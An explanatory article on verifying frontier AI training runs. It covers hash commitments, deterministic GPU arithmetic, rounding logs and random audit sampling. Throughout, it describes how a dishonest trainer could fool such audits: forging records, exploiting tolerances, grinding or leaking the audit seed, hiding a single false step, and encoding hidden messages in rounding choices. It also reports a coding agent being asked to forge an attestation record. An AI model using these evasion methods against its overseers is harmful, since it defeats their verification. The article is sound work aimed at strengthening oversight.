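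A GPU would hash these tensors while it continues training. Hashing 35 GB at an assumed 80 to 120 GB per second would take 300 to 450 milliseconds, which fits within a step of about one second. The paper reports that just reading the tensors from memory adds 0.2% to training time, and that a simple two-pass program adds 1.6 to 3.3%. These look like measurements, but the paper does not describe the tests. Its main estimate, 0.5 to 1.5%, assumes a better-optimised program and, according to the paper, still needs testing on realistic training runs. On a $100 million run, that overhead would cost $0.5 million to $1.5 million.

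The 35 GB figure covers only one slice of a batch. A batch of about 4 million tokens would contain 2,048 such slices and produce roughly 70 TB. Many chips would share this work, so the time need not grow in proportion, but the paper does not calculate the load for a whole cluster. The figure also leaves out the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's state. These may add little if each chip hashes only its own share. The weights of Llama 3.1, divided among 16,384 chips, come to about 50 MB per chip. Because the output of one layer is the input of the next, a trainer could hash it once and reuse the root, which would avoid almost a quarter of the hashing.

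### Two hash functions

The trainer in this design hashes its tensors with a function called Poseidon, while the network tap hashes traffic with SHA-256. The trainer uses Poseidon because it requires far fewer equations in a zero-knowledge proof. A proof system translates a computation into equations, called constraints, over whole numbers that wrap around at a prime. Poseidon multiplies and adds these numbers, so one hash takes only about 75 constraints. SHA-256 rotates and combines individual bits, which ordinary chips do very quickly, but a proof needs about 7,500 constraints per hash.

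An opening with 30 levels would therefore take 2,250 constraints with Poseidon and 225,000 with SHA-256. The paper gives 1,500 for Poseidon, which does not match its figure per hash. An audit opens thousands of entries. Using SHA-256 for the tensors would require about 100 times as many constraints in this part of the proof, while saving the trainer less than 1% in GPU time.

The network tap, by contrast, has to hash data as fast as the machines exchange it, which in a large cluster is several hundred gigabytes per second. Programmable network hardware computes Poseidon at less than 1 GB per second, whereas manufacturers can put many SHA-256 circuits side by side on one device to increase throughput.

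Poseidon's speed also affects the trainer's overhead. The paper does not say which hash function reached 80 to 120 GB per second on a GPU. If Poseidon is also much slower on a GPU, the overhead estimate of 0.5 to 1.5% is too low.

### How large to make a leaf

The designer of a Merkle tree also has to decide how much data to put in each leaf. To open one number, the proof must hash the entire leaf that contains it and then climb to the root. Small leaves are quick to hash but make the tree taller. Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost for a message of 1 GB hashed with SHA-256:

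| Leaf size | Levels | Constraints for the climb | Constraints for the leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 25 | 190,000 | 7,500 | About 200,000 |
| 16 KB | 16 | 120,000 | 1.9 million | About 2 million |
| 64 KB | 14 | 105,000 | 7.5 million | About 7.6 million |
| 1 MB | 10 | 75,000 | 120 million | About 120 million |

Without a tree, the proof would have to hash the whole message, which would take about 100 billion constraints. Proofs need the fewest constraints when the leaves are smallest, but small leaves create more work for the tap. At 32 bytes per leaf, the tap would hash about three times as much data as the message contains, because it must also combine all the leaf hashes. It would also have to track millions of boundaries that may not line up with network packets. The paper therefore recommends leaves of 16 to 64 KB.

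The trainer faces the same choice for its own trees, and the paper is inconsistent about it. Its cost model assumes one number per leaf. Each number takes two bytes, but combining two 32-byte hashes means hashing 64 bytes, so the tree would require about 32 times as much hashing as the tensors alone. At the assumed speed, hashing for 35 GB of tensors would then take roughly ten seconds instead of less than half a second.

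The paper's worked example opens whole rows of a tensor, which suggests that using one leaf per row would be a better solution. The trainer would then hash barely more data than the tensors contain. A row of 16,384 numbers takes up 32 KB and needs about 512 Poseidon hashes. Those hashes add about 38,000 constraints, far fewer than the 1.5 million needed to recompute one entry of a matrix product from that row.

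### What the trainer has to keep

A trainer cannot recover data from its hash, so to pass an audit it must either store the data or be able to recompute it. One snapshot of Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights takes 810 GB, at two bytes per weight. Peigné and colleagues propose that the trainer keep a rolling window of snapshots, saving the weights at every step and deleting the oldest ones. A window of 100 steps takes 81 TB, which they expect to cost about $50,000 a year to store.

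Keeping every snapshot from a run of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes (PB) of storage. At the same price per terabyte, this would cost $50 million a year, half the budget of a $100 million run.

These figures count only the weights, but the Adam optimiser also keeps two running averages for every weight. The paper requires Com(wₜ) to cover the optimiser's state but gives no size for it. If the trainer stores both averages in a 32-bit format, as is common, they add 3.24 TB to each snapshot. Each snapshot would then take 4.05 TB, five times the published figure, and the whole run would take 405 PB. Some trainers also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, which would add 1.62 TB per snapshot. An auditor needs this extra data to check whether the optimiser produced the right new weights, but not to check a forward pass.

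The alternative is to save the full state less often and recompute the steps in between. This requires the computation to repeat exactly, and it can also be expensive. Suppose that, after the run, the auditor picks 1,000 of the 100,000 steps at random, the number that the paper uses in its main security calculation. For each saved state, the trainer has to repeat the run up to the last step that the auditor picked before the next saved state. On average, this works out as follows:

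| Full state saved every | Storage | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 405 PB | 1% |
| 10 steps | 40.5 PB | 5% |
| 100 steps | 4.05 PB | 37% |
| 1,000 steps | 405 TB | 90% |

Saving a state every 100 steps would cost about $2.5 million a year in storage, but repeating 37% of a $100 million run could cost tens of millions. The paper's estimate that the trainer's total overhead would be 2 to 10% excludes both costs because it assumes a window of 100 steps. An auditor who waited until the end could then check only the last 0.1% of the run, so the paper proposes auditing the run in windows, while the trainer still has the data.

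### Hashing a projection of the weights

Liu and Sharma avoid most of this storage by checking updates during the run, so the trainer can discard each old state soon afterwards. Their system also hashes what they call a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers computed from the weights, instead of hashing every weight.

For each weight matrix θ, the system computes:

r = θ · Q

Q is a fixed random matrix with d rows and l columns, where d is the number of weights in each row of θ and l is a chosen fraction of d. The columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying θ by Q replaces each row of d weights with l weighted sums. The system hashes the sums for each weight matrix together with the step number and the matrix number, then combines these hashes into one.

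A small example shows why this makes it hard to hide a change. Suppose a row has four weights, 5, 2, 7 and 4, and we compute two sums. The first adds the weights, which gives 18. The second multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 before adding, which gives 46. (A real Q would contain random fractions.)

If a trainer changes one weight, the plain sum changes. If it changes two weights but keeps the plain sum the same, one weight must rise by as much as the other falls. The second sum then changes, because the two weights have different multipliers. To keep both sums the same, the trainer must change at least three weights. For example, the weights 6, 0, 8 and 4 also give sums of 18 and 46.

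In general, a change that leaves all l sums the same must affect at least l + 1 of a row's weights. Any l rows of a random Q are linearly independent, so no combination of them adds up to zero unless every multiplier is zero. If a change to l or fewer weights left the sums the same, the changes would be nonzero multipliers that make those rows add up to zero. For a row of 4,096 weights and a sketch of 1%, l is 41, so the trainer would have to change at least 42 weights to keep the sums the same.

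The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. The tests allow for this by accepting differences of about 1 part in 100,000 between sketches. However, the system stores a hash of the sums, and even a tiny difference in the sums would produce a different hash. The paper does not make clear how an auditor with different hardware would compare their own sums with the stored hash.

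The sketch lets an auditor who later receives a model recompute the sums and look for the matching hash in the record. The optimiser's state only has to be the same at the end of one update and the start of the next, so the system uses a faster hash for it, with new random multipliers each time. Each round of this hash misses a difference with a probability of at most one half, so ten rounds would miss it at most about once in 1,000 cases.

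The system also hashes the training data in two ways. An ordinary cryptographic hash covers the whole batch, and a rolling hash covers every sequence of L consecutive tokens, where L is fixed in advance. Anyone can check whether a passage appeared in the declared data by hashing it and searching the record for a match.

The software signs every record in its chain and replaces its signing key each time, so someone who stole the current key could not use it to re-sign earlier records.

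### Checking updates as they happen

For each update, the system of Liu and Sharma goes through these steps:

1. It records hashes of the batch, the weights and the optimiser's state before the update.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the system records hashes of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. The system derives a random number from the record so far and some secret data. If the number falls below a threshold, it checks the update. In the main tests, the threshold was set to check 1% of updates.
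4. To check an update, the system restores the old state and runs the committed training step again. It compares the sketch of the weights and the entire optimiser state with the trainer's results. It also compares one weight chosen at random and adds both values to the record.

To save GPU memory, the system copies the optimiser's state to the host computer during the forward pass. It recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new weights instead of storing them. Rounding can make the recovered weights differ slightly from the originals, so an exact comparison would have to allow for that.

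A trainer that secretly uses different data will get different gradients and therefore a different optimiser state, which a check would reveal. Each false update has about a 1% chance of being caught, so the chance of catching at least one is 63% for 100 false updates and over 99% for 500.

The guarantee is much weaker if the trainer edits the weights directly and leaves the optimiser's state alone. If the edit also preserves the sketch, only the check of one randomly chosen weight can catch it. For a model with 2 billion weights, a change to 42 of them would have about a 2 in 10 billion chance of being caught. The paper's theorem covers the worst case, so the protection it guarantees for large models is close to zero. In practice, the system relies on useful edits being larger or disturbing the sketch.

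Liu and Sharma tested this on a model with 100 million weights. They used an optimiser to search for edits that would change the model's behaviour on chosen passages without changing its sketch or its behaviour on training text. In one version, they restricted the search to directions that should not affect the sketch. The sketch still detected every edited model they reported, and the chosen behaviour was harder to change when the search also had to keep the sketch the same. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one method of attack failed on a small model.

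### Tests and overhead

Liu and Sharma tested the system on one or two GPUs by replacing, adding and removing training sequences without declaring the changes. When checking 1% of updates, the system detected nearly all attacks that were large enough to poison a model, according to earlier research. Liu and Sharma also ran the statistical test of Choi and colleagues for comparison, and it could not reliably detect added data.

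For the largest model, with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These figures are measurements, unlike the 0.5 to 1.5% in the design of Peigné and colleagues, and they cover copying the optimiser's state, signing the records and repeating 1% of the updates as well as hashing. Most of the extra time came from copying and from waiting for the software to write its records. The system can do much of the copying while the GPUs exchange data, so a run that spends less time on communication might slow down more. Nobody has tested the system on the thousands of chips that a frontier run uses.

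An auditor can check the finished record in one pass on a single processor core. The record grows with the length of the run, but the auditor doesn't need to hold all of it in memory.

### The attestation program

The checks run on the trainer's own machines, so the trainer could interfere with them. Liu and Sharma therefore put the signing keys and the secret data for the random draws inside an obfuscated program, one written to be hard to read or modify. They assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the record. If the trainer extracted the keys, it could sign a record of a run that never took place.

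This is an assumption about engineering, and the evidence for it is thin. The program shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, and the paper describes its protection against tampering there as best-effort. The researchers gave a copy of the software to Kimi K3, a language model working as a coding agent, and asked it to forge a valid record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and a company or government with a large training run to hide could put far more effort into forging a record.

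The paper's formal argument assumes that a cryptographic method such as a zkVM, which proves that a program ran correctly, protects the attestation program. The researchers used obfuscation instead because it is faster, so the overhead they measured applies only to the version with weaker protection.

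## Making the computation repeat exactly

A hash shows only whether two results are identical. If an auditor reruns a step and one bit of one weight differs, the hash changes, and the auditor cannot tell from it whether the cause was a rounding error or a different training procedure. The trainer has the same problem, because it must regenerate the tensors it did not store and open them against roots it published weeks earlier. The audit therefore needs bit-exact determinism, which means that rerunning a step must reproduce every bit of the result.

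### Why the same step can give different results

Chips round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result, as the earlier example with 1,000, 4 and 4 showed. This does no harm if the order stays the same, and Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that it often does. He ran finished language models repeatedly on the same type of GPU, with the same software and batch size, and usually got identical results, even on different physical cards. Changing the type of GPU, the software version or the batch size could change the results, but in a repeatable way, so an auditor who knows these conditions can copy them. Results varied from run to run only when the software let parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

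Training software does this more often than the software Cankaya tested. The main cause is the backward pass of attention. To compute the gradient for one query, a GPU must add contributions from every key that the model compared with it. FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, divides the keys among the GPU's processors (an H100 has 132). By default, each processor adds its contribution as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on small differences in timing. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same backward pass ten times, and the largest deviation in the gradient averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

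Matrix multiplication is easier to repeat exactly. NVIDIA's library for it, cuBLAS, sometimes splits one long sum among several groups of processors. Large training batches keep the GPU busy without this splitting, so a trainer can usually turn it off with little slowdown. GPUs also add numbers over the network, for example when they combine gradients. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, offers several ways to do this, and some do not fix the order of addition.

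### What determinism costs

Peigné and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, using a deterministic version of each operation, and compared the time per step with that of ordinary training.

| Sequence length (tokens) | Ordinary step (ms) | Deterministic step (ms) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 | 540.3 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 | 1,038.0 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 | 1,222.0 | 8.2% |

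Matrix multiplication accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of the slowdown, and communication for almost none. The rest came from attention, whose backward pass took 23 to 82% longer in deterministic mode. The increase was largest for long sequences.

The estimate that determinism would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to a $100 million run applies these percentages to a model almost 60 times larger. The true figure could be lower at the same sequence lengths, because attention takes up a smaller share of the work in wider models, and the layers of Llama 3.1 405B are four times as wide as those of a 7B Llama. But developers often finish pre-training on sequences much longer than 8,192 tokens, for which Peigné and colleagues give no measurements.

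### A faster order for attention

Qiang and colleagues worked on the attention problem, starting from the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3. In the backward pass, this mode can process up to 37.9% less data per second than the ordinary mode. Much of the loss comes from processors waiting for each other. If they all start with the same block of queries, they finish their contributions to it at the same time and have to wait their turn to add them.

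Their solution is to start each processor on a different block. With three processors and three blocks of queries, the schedule looks like this:

| Time | Processor A | Processor B | Processor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
| 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 1 |
| 3 | Block 3 | Block 1 | Block 2 |

No two processors add to the same block at once, and the order in which they add to each block is fixed. Block 1, for example, always receives contributions from A, then C, then B. The schedule is more complicated for language models because each token attends only to earlier tokens, so some processors have less work than others.

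On NVIDIA H800s, the new schedules made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as in the older deterministic mode. Over a whole transformer block, including the forward pass, the gain over that mode averaged about 5%, which Qiang and colleagues say agrees with their experience of training on thousands of GPUs. Even if the largest speed-up applied to the case with the largest loss, the deterministic backward pass would still process about 20% less data per second than the ordinary version. These results do not meet the target of Peigné and colleagues, who want the overhead for attention to be below 5% on sequences of at least 8,192 tokens.

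The Chinese developer DeepSeek also wrote deterministic software for its V4 models. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims in its technical report that overhead is minimal across all the routines.

### Tensor parallelism

The tests on eight H100s spread the weights among the GPUs but did not split individual multiplications. Large training runs usually do both. In tensor parallelism, each GPU in a server multiplies part of a matrix, and the GPUs then add their partial results together. They do this in every layer, so communication delays add up quickly.

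Peigné and colleagues found that NCCL's fast method for this sum stopped being deterministic when messages exceeded 128 MB. One of the two deterministic settings reduced bandwidth by 64%, and the other by 89%. They estimate that even the faster of these two settings could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, which their total overhead figure of 2 to 10% does not include.

Peigné and colleagues expect the slow setting to have a small effect, because GPUs can communicate while they calculate. Their example is a 100 MB message, which would take about 0.6 milliseconds at the reduced speed. But a message of that size is below the 128 MB limit, so it wouldn't need the slow setting. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, the message would be about 268 MB. A trainer might be able to split it into smaller pieces, but they did not test this.

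They propose writing a special routine for the sum instead. Tensor parallelism normally connects the same eight GPUs and sends messages of the same size at every step, so a programmer could fix the order of addition in advance. Nobody has yet shown that such a routine would run at full speed. Other ways of dividing the work look easier to make deterministic. The sum between servers was deterministic at every size they tried, although they tested only two servers.

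### When the auditor has different hardware

An auditor may not have the trainer's type of GPU, and different types add numbers in different orders even when nothing depends on timing. Each generation of NVIDIA chips has its own circuits for adding products. The chips also approximate functions such as exponentials, and Cankaya found the results could differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last binary place.

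One solution is to imitate the trainer's chip in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and rounds every result exactly as several NVIDIA GPUs do. It correctly predicted every bit of a forward pass through Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. To imitate the exponential function alone, he had to record the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input, which took up 4 GB. The program does not cover the backward pass or the optimiser, and he has not tuned it for speed.

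Cankaya's work shows how precise a training specification must be. The schema of Peigné and colleagues lists left-to-right addition as an example of an order the trainer could declare, and their checker rounds each sum to the nearest representable value. According to Cankaya, an A100 instead adds eight products to the running total in one operation and cuts off the surplus digits. Unless the specification describes this behaviour and the checker reproduces it, an honest trainer will fail the audit.

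### Copying the trainer's rounding decisions

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh let the auditor use a different GPU from the trainer's by having the trainer log how it rounds. The trainer computes in 64 bits instead of the 32 the model needs, then rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs begin in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

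Rounding can fail to make the two parties' results match when a value lies almost halfway between two rounded values. Suppose both parties round to one decimal place. The trainer's GPU computes 2.4499 and rounds down to 2.4, while the auditor's computes 2.4501 and rounds up to 2.5. The difference has grown from 0.0002 to 0.1, and it will spread through the rest of the run. If the trainer records that it rounded down, the auditor can do the same and also get 2.4.

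The auditor must not copy every decision, however. If the trainer computes 2.4001 and the auditor 2.3999, both get 2.4 by rounding to the nearest value. The trainer rounded down, but an auditor who also rounded down would get 2.3. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values that are far enough from the nearest rounded value. The full procedure is as follows:

1. The trainer runs each layer in 64-bit arithmetic, in both the forward and the backward pass, and rounds the output to 32 bits.
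2. For each number, it logs "down", "up" or "ignore". Five entries fit into one byte.
3. The auditor repeats the training with the same data and seed on its own GPU.
4. Where the log gives a direction and the auditor's GPU has rounded the other way, the auditor changes its result to match.
5. The two parties compare their Merkle roots.

The method works only if the two GPUs' outputs differ by much less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. Srivastava and colleagues found that this held for the common operations they tested.

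In tests, the trainer and the auditor each trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The tests covered every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights in each case, but their models diverged when the auditor rounded without the log.

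With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for one step was 96 MB for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The auditor used hardly any of it. For ResNet-50, only about 25 of the log's about 456 million entries per step changed the auditor's result.

### Rounding logs on a large model

The log for GPT-2 was small because each batch held only 512 tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the six tensors per layer that Peigné and colleagues want to hash contain about 35 trillion numbers in a batch of 4 million tokens. At 1.6 bits per number, the log would be about 7 TB per step before further compression, more than a full snapshot of the weights and optimiser state. A trainer whose own hardware repeats the computation exactly could avoid storing most of this data by rerunning the steps the auditor picks and writing logs only for those.

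The log also gives a dishonest trainer some choice. A trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use can find the values that the auditor would accept rounded either way. With n such values, it can choose between 2ⁿ versions of the model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let the trainer plant a backdoor of its choosing, because it must still use the agreed data and settings. They also found that GPU differences changed the model less than reordering the data did. This finding is reassuring if the client would accept any order, but less so if the audit fixes the order to stop the trainer from exploiting it.

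This freedom would probably grow in a frontier run. Developers commonly store numbers in a 16-bit format and add them in 32 bits. This leaves 16 spare bits to absorb the differences between GPUs, compared with 29 in the experiments. Two GPUs' results for the same value would fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary roughly 8,000 times as often. For a model like ResNet-50, that would be about one value in 2,000 instead of one in 18 million.

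Srivastava and colleagues deferred training across many GPUs to later work. The 2026 designs use other methods. Peigné and colleagues have the trainer declare its chip type in advance, Cankaya emulates the chip, and Liu and Sharma allow small differences in the results.

### Accepting results that are close enough

An auditor can also accept any result within a set distance of its own. Proof-of-Learning and SciCheck both use such a tolerance. The trainer can then use its fastest software, and the auditor can use whatever hardware it has. However, the auditor can't tell from hashes how close two results are, so the trainer has to store and reveal the numbers themselves. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving GPT-2's weights would take 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much as their log.

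The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest runs, and a trainer can exploit any remaining margin. Suppose an auditor accepts differences of 1 part in 100,000 and checks each step from the trainer's own recorded starting point. A trainer could raise one weight by that proportion at every step and pass every check. The weight would be about 1% larger after 1,000 steps and 2.7 times its original size after 100,000. Ordinary training would counteract some changes, but the checks would not stop them. According to Srivastava and colleagues, earlier researchers exploited such tolerances to forge Proof-of-Learning records.

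Cankaya is also concerned about hidden messages. If either of two values is acceptable, a trainer can encode one bit by choosing between them. At one bit per weight, a trainer could hide about 50 GB in a single checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights. The trainer could also blame rounding for differences that came from altered software or undeclared examples in a batch. Statistical tests can limit how much a trainer hides this way, but they can't reduce it to zero.

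Exact matching removes this excuse and lets the auditor use rounding errors as evidence. The errors depend on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size, so a trainer that lies about any of these will often get different bits. A tolerance can be enough for an auditor who only wants to catch large deviations, such as training on a different dataset, but it is a poor defence against a trainer that makes small, deliberate changes over a long run.

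### Silent hardware errors

Even a fully deterministic run will sometimes fail to repeat because a chip returns a wrong value without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Peigné and colleagues assume one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so it would have 100 to 1,000 events at that rate. This estimate is rough because it relies on two 2021 studies, mainly of ordinary processors rather than GPUs.

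A hardware error like this looks like tampering to an auditor. A flipped bit is the same whether a faulty circuit or an engineer changed it, and the rest of the step follows correctly from the wrong value. The error normally doesn't recur when the trainer reruns the step, so the new tensors don't match the published roots, and even an honest trainer cannot open the commitments.

If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, it should expect 1 to 10 of them to contain an error of this kind. If it therefore allows ten failures, a trainer that falsified 500 steps but had no hardware errors would fail about five checks on average and would almost always stay within the limit.

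The problem is worse if the trainer saves its full state only occasionally. A rerun from the last saved state would not reproduce the original error, so every step from the error to the next saved state would come out differently. With 100 errors spread at random over the run and a saved state every 1,000 steps, a rerun could not reproduce about 37% of all steps. With 1,000 errors, the figure would be about 90%. A trainer could reduce this share by rerunning steps during training and saving its state whenever it found an error, but the reruns would take computing time.

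Peigné and colleagues list telling real hardware faults from cheating as an open problem. They suggest looking for patterns in the errors, since real faults should be random or match known causes such as overheating or a damaged row of memory. Researchers would first have to measure how often current GPUs make such errors and what the errors look like. Even then, a careful cheater could try to imitate the pattern.

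### Whether a whole training stack can repeat exactly

Cankaya also wrote MIRI's system overview, which relies on exact replay to verify what a data centre has computed. A critic argued in the comments that he had underestimated how hard exact replay is. It fails unless the framework, mathematical libraries, communication software, compiler, custom routines and data pipeline are all deterministic. Some operations have no deterministic version, and vendors keep much of the code closed. Any update could also break determinism, so a developer would have to freeze its software or test it again after every change. The critic expected developers to respond by moving serious work to unmonitored hardware.

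Cankaya replied that determinism is already normal for running finished models, as long as the conditions stay the same. In his view, developers also have their own reason to want it, since it makes training more stable, and DeepSeek's software shows that they are moving toward it. An auditor would mainly need to know the order in which numbers were added, which reveals little about the model.

The critic accepted this for finished models but not for training. Training is not deterministic by default, and each step depends on the one before, so checking a step in isolation takes an auditor a lot of work. The critic also warned that an auditor could get used to ignoring false alarms and miss a real cheat among them.

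The published evidence supports Cankaya's view that a single training run can repeat exactly. Qiang and colleagues, some of them at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. Saved states also partly resolve the objection that training steps depend on one another, because an auditor can start from the recorded weights and optimiser state, although these are expensive to store.

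The critic's objection about updates is stronger. In Cankaya's own tests, major library updates changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%. A trainer would therefore have to keep its software fixed for months or declare each update as an amendment to the specification. That is easier for one pre-training run, which repeats the same step many thousands of times, than for a data centre where engineers run new experiments every day. The critic's warning about false alarms also still applies, since even deterministic software can't prevent hardware errors.

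## Choosing which steps to check and running them again

Rerunning every step would take too much compute, even if the auditor can reproduce each one exactly, so the audit checks a random sample. The sample is useful only if the trainer cannot predict it while they can still change the record.

### Committing to the audit seed

In the design of Peigné and colleagues, the auditor makes a commitment too. The order is as follows:

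1. Before training starts, the auditor picks a random audit seed and publishes a hiding commitment to it.
2. The trainer trains the model and adds one link to the public chain at each step.
3. After the last step, the auditor signs the end of the chain. This freezes the record.
4. The auditor opens its commitment and reveals the seed.
5. A fixed formula turns the seed into a list of steps, then a list of layers within those steps, then a list of individual numbers within those layers.

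The toy hash for pairs, which keeps the last two digits of 3a + 7b + 1, can serve as an example of the formula. In a run of 100 steps with a seed of 58, the first three draws are 82, 89 and 96, the hashes of (58, 1), (58, 2) and (58, 3). A seed of 59 gives 85, 92 and 99. A real formula produces numbers with no visible pattern, but anyone who knows the seed can still work out the whole sample.

Without the commitment, an auditor could read the finished record and then pick a seed that avoided certain steps as a favour to the trainer, or one that exposed steps it was curious about. Peigné and colleagues also let the auditor choose steps by hand during training, in response to what the trainer has published. That could help if something looked suspicious, but their security calculation covers only samples derived from the seed.

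### If the trainer learns the sample early

In the earlier one-weight model, with both examples in every batch, each step halves the weight and adds 1.3. An honest run of four steps produces the weights 2, 2.3, 2.45, 2.525, 2.5625. A trainer who knows that the auditor will check only step 3 can publish 2, 9, 4, 3.3, 7 instead. Step 3 correctly goes from 4 to 3.3, but the trainer made up the other steps.

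The same trick works on a large run. If the trainer knows which 1,000 of 100,000 steps the auditor will check, it can compute those steps correctly from invented starting weights and fill in the rest with random numbers. The trainer would pass every check on the sampled steps after doing 1% of the computation.

Even partial knowledge of which steps will be checked helps the trainer. In SciCheck, the trainer commits to its checkpoints at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), and the verifier can then draw stretches of that epoch to check. The total number of draws is fixed, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that once all of them have appeared, the trainer knows nobody will check the rest of the run. With ten draws spread at random over 25 epochs, about the last 7% of the run would be unprotected on average. They suggest deciding separately for each stretch whether to check it,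 so that the trainer can't learn anything about later draws from earlier ones. Liu and Sharma's system already does this for each update.

### Public randomness

A bribed or hacked auditor could leak the secret seed to the trainer, and the public record would look the same as in an honest audit.

The alternative is a random value that nobody knows until the record is closed, such as the hash of a future blockchain block or the output of a public randomness service. *OVIG* hashes such a value together with the Merkle roots of the final model and the saved states to produce the audit seed. Anyone can check this calculation, and it doesn't require a secret. The parties must agree in advance which block or output to use; otherwise, someone could wait for a favourable one.

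The later value is essential because, if the seed came only from the trainer's own roots, the trainer could keep trying new seeds until the sample missed every false step. It would change one of the random numbers it mixes into the leaves, compute the new root, and see which steps the resulting seed selects. If 1% of its steps were false and the sample contained 1,000 steps, the trainer would need about 23,000 attempts on average, and each attempt takes only a few hashes.

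Public randomness from a blockchain also has a weakness, because whoever produces a block may be able to discard it and try for another. An audit could hash the auditor's secret seed together with a later public value. To steer which steps are checked, a trainer would then need to learn the seed and also influence the public value.

### How many steps to check

Let f be the share of steps that are false. A step drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − f. If the auditor draws k steps independently, the probability that all of them are honest, so that the audit misses the fraud, is:

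P(miss) = (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of missing every false step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Drawing without repeats from a run of 100,000 steps lowers it slightly, to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives the chance of catching at least one false step in a run of that size, drawing without repeats and assuming that checking a false step always exposes it.

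| False steps | 100 checked | 1,000 checked | 10,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 99.997% | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 63% | 99.996% | Over 99.999% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 9.5% | 63% | 99.997% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To find how many steps to check, the auditor can turn the formula around. For a miss probability of at most τ:

k ≥ ln(1/τ) / −ln(1 − f) ≈ ln(1/τ) / f

The approximation holds when f is small. To have at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing fraud in 1% of steps, the auditor must check 1,375 steps. For fraud in 0.1% of steps, it must check about 13,800. The formula does not depend on the length of the run, so 1,375 checks are also enough for a run of a million steps if 1% of them are false.

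Sampling is therefore good at catching a trainer who invents much of a run or uses undeclared data throughout, but it will probably miss a single false step, which may be all the trainer needs to cheat. A trainer could secretly train a second model of the same shape, follow the committed procedure for 60,000 steps, and then record the second model's weights as the result of the next step. If the trainer followed the procedure honestly from there, step 60,001 would be the only false one in the record, and an audit of 1,000 steps would have a 1% chance of finding it.

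A jump like this would stand out if the auditor could see how far the weights moved at each step, but the chain contains only hashes. Peigné and colleagues discuss a later upgrade in which the trainer would prove every step, with each proof building on the last. This would remove the gap left by checking only a sample of steps, but they do not consider it ready to deploy.

### The soundness bound

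Peigné and colleagues add up the ways in which a false run could pass the audit. Their bound has five main terms:

| How a false run could pass | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|
| The trainer finds different data that fit a published hash | The chance of doing this once, times the number of steps |
| The auditor checks a false step but misses the false part | The chance of missing every false layer, plus the chance of missing every false number in the layers checked, times the number of sampled steps |
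| The sample contains no false steps | (1 − f)ᵏ |
| A zero-knowledge proof of a false statement passes | The chance for one proof, times the number of sampled steps plus one for the genesis proof |
| The trainer predicts the seed from its commitment, or the auditor opens the commitment to a different seed | The chance of breaking the commitment in either way |

Two smaller terms cover a flaw in the formula that derives the sample and a forgery of the auditor's signature.

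The third term is the largest. With 1,000 sampled steps and 1% of steps false, it is the 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ calculated above, or about 1 in 23,000. The cryptographic terms should be far smaller. Cryptographers often aim for a failure chance near 2⁻¹²⁸, but Peigné and colleagues do not claim this for the whole audit, which they call "detection-grade".

The figure of 1 in 23,000 assumes the auditor checks each sampled step thoroughly. Suppose a trainer falsifies one of the 126 layers in 1% of its steps, and the auditor checks 20 layers of each sampled step. Each draw then has about a 0.16% chance of finding the fraud, and 1,000 draws miss it about 20% of the time.

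Thorough checks take a lot of computation, and the budget proposed in the same paper allows only ten full steps to be checked. If 1% of a trainer's steps are false, checking ten would catch the trainer less than 10% of the time. The budget also covers more than 10,000 smaller checks, but most of them test a single operation, which can be correct even when its input data are false. The security calculation therefore applies to a different audit from the one the budget covers.

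The bound also doesn't account for an auditor leaking the seed, because the fifth term covers only a trainer working out the seed from the published commitment.

### When the trainer cannot open a sampled step

A trainer that cannot open a sampled entry fails the audit, and the auditor does not draw again. Otherwise, a cheating trainer could avoid revealing any false step in the sample by claiming to have lost its data. Srivastava and colleagues similarly fail a trainer that refuses to share a requested part of its Merkle tree within the time limit.

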